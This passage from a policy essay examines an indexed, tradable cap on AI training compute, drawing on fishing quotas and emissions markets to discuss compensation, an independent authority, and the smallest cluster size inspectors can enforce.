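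Exceptions for particular uses also loosen the limit. MIRI's draft treaty allows larger runs for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, subject to a veto by either council member. Under a cap, the authority would have to subtract these runs from the total, because otherwise developers would try to avoid the cap by classifying their models under an exempt use such as medical technology.

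### Fixed amounts or shares

Developers will have paid for their allowances, so a cap that keeps falling raises the question of whether to compensate them. New Zealand faced this problem after it introduced tradable quotas for its main commercial fish species in 1986. Each quota gave its owner a permanent right to catch a fixed number of tonnes, so the government had to buy quota back to reduce the total catch. Scientists then found that some stocks, notably orange roughy, could support only much smaller catches than they had thought, and buying back enough quota would have been very expensive.

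In 1990 the government converted the quotas into percentages of a total that it could change. A company with 5% of a 10,000-tonne catch may land 500 tonnes. If the minister cuts the total to 6,000 tonnes, the company may land 300. The companies received some compensation during the transition, but the government no longer had to buy quota every time it cut the total. Each stock now has 100 million shares, which give their owners a new catch entitlement every year. Owners can sell a year's entitlement and keep the shares.

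Permanent rights to fixed amounts of compute would be very expensive for the authority to buy back. At €3.6 million per allowance and 5% interest, a permanent right to one allowance a year is worth €72 million. Cutting the cap from 100 allowances to 33.3 would mean buying back 66.7 of these rights for €4.8 billion. If developers held shares of the cap instead, the authority would pay nothing. A developer with a 10% share would receive ten allowances in the first year, 3.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third. If its own efficiency grew at g, its effective compute would stay the same.

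Shares would work less well for compute than for fish. A fishing company gains from a smaller catch if the stock recovers, because its share then yields more fish. An AI developer would get no similar benefit from a lower cap. Permanent shares would also favour the first owners, as grandfathering does. The authority could instead auction shares that last two or three years, which would give developers some certainty and still let new companies bid regularly.

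The American market in sulphur dioxide allowances shows what can happen when a government changes the rules without compensation. Under the 1990 law that created the Acid Rain Program, an allowance was a limited authorisation to emit and explicitly not a property right. In 2005 EPA issued a rule that would have made eastern power stations surrender two allowances per ton from 2010. Companies expected allowances to become scarce, and the price rose to about $1,600 at the end of that year. A court struck the rule down in 2008. EPA then replaced it with new limits and new allowances, and companies could not use the old allowances to comply. By 2012 an old allowance sold for less than a dollar.

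Emissions kept falling because the new limits were stricter, but companies that had cut pollution early and saved their allowances lost nearly all of that investment. This is a serious problem for carbon or sulphur markets, which depend on companies cutting emissions before the cap tightens. It matters less for compute, where an authority has good reasons to discourage saving allowances anyway.

A compute law could copy the American wording and state that developers have no right to compensation when the cap changes. The authority should still honour allowances it has already issued. If a company buys 38 allowances for a run and the authority cancels half of them a month later, the company has wasted the chip time and may have a claim in court, however the law defines an allowance. If allowances last twelve months, honouring them delays a revision by at most a year, and the authority can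 make future batches smaller immediately. It should keep the power to stop a dangerous run, perhaps refunding the auction price.

An indexed cap's credibility depends more on its formula than on its size. According to Dwyer, dozens of investment organisations told EU governments during the 2026 review that "policy stability is the cheapest investment stimulus". Developers could not know the cap's size three years ahead, but they could know the formula, who applies it and when. They would also know that lobbying could not change last quarter's efficiency figure, provided the legislature left the formula alone.

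### An independent authority

A government that has promised a tight cap will be tempted to loosen it when prices rise or an election approaches. Many countries face the same temptation with interest rates and leave those to an independent central bank. A 2007 US Senate climate bill, which failed, would have created a Carbon Market Efficiency Board with the power to let companies borrow more allowances when prices were too high. European economists have since proposed a carbon central bank for the EU ETS, but the EU chose automatic rules for its reserve instead. Britain's independent Climate Change Committee recommends limits on emissions, but Parliament decides them.

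For compute, the legislature could choose how much effective compute to permit, which is a political decision because it weighs the benefits of better AI against its dangers. The authority would then calculate the number of allowances every month or quarter, a mostly technical task. To protect the authority's officials from pressure, the law could give them long fixed terms and ban them from working for developers for some years afterwards. The Director-General in MIRI's draft treaty would have less protection, because the term is four years, renewable once, and the council can end it early.

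A compute authority would be harder to hold to account than a central bank, because it would itself estimate the effective compute on which it is judged, whereas somebody else publishes the inflation rate. To please developers, it could report a low g and claim to have met its target. A separate body should therefore measure efficiency and publish its methods. Ministers would also insist on some control over decisions that affect national security. The law could let them override the authority by a public vote of the legislature, with the existing cap staying in force until then.

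### How low the cap can fall

An indexed cap eventually becomes too small to enforce. At 10²⁴ FLOP per allowance, the first year's 100 allowances cover 10²⁶ FLOP. Year five's 1.2 allowances cover what 100 H100s can do in a year at 40% of peak speed. By year ten, the cap for all developers combined is less than a single H100 can do in half a year.

| g | Cap in year five | Years until one H100 could use the whole cap |
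|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.8 allowances | 22 |
| 3 | 1.2 allowances | 8 |
| 10 | 0.01 allowances | 4 |

Starting with ten times as many allowances would add only about two years at g = 3. The figures may be somewhat pessimistic because some algorithms improve more slowly in small runs, but they leave out better chips. After almost ten years of algorithmic progress, a desktop computer with a fifth of an H100's speed could match the effective compute of the whole first-year cap in a year. If the same money also buys 49% more computation each year, reaching that point takes about seven years.

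In practice the limit comes sooner, since inspectors can't find every small group of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that 100,000 chips on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a run of 10²⁴. Its draft treaty requires monitoring for any cluster faster than 16 H100s, but the institute concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters that small. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, or five years at 40% of full speed. That margin seems comfortable under a fixed ceiling, but at g = 3 an indexed cap would fall below one year's output from such a cluster in less than six years. If inspectors could reliably find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, the cap would be too low for them to enforce in about two years.

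Below that point, further cuts would restrict law-abiding developers but not secret projects. The authority could lower the size at which owners must register their chips, but it would soon be inspecting universities and small companies. MIRI set its lower threshold of 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and at g = 3 the entire cap would fall below that threshold in year ten. Extending controls to consumer chips, as Plan A's fallback would, could give the authority more time but would intrude much more on privacy.

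The law should therefore set a minimum cap, based on the smallest cluster inspectors can reliably find. Once indexing had lowered the cap to that minimum, the authority would stop cutting allowances, and effective compute would begin to grow at g again. By then the government would need other controls in place, such as limits on the inference that companies use for AI research or restrictions on the most dangerous algorithms. If the smallest cluster inspectors could reliably find had 1,000 chips, and g were 3, the government would have about two years after the market opened to prepare these controls.
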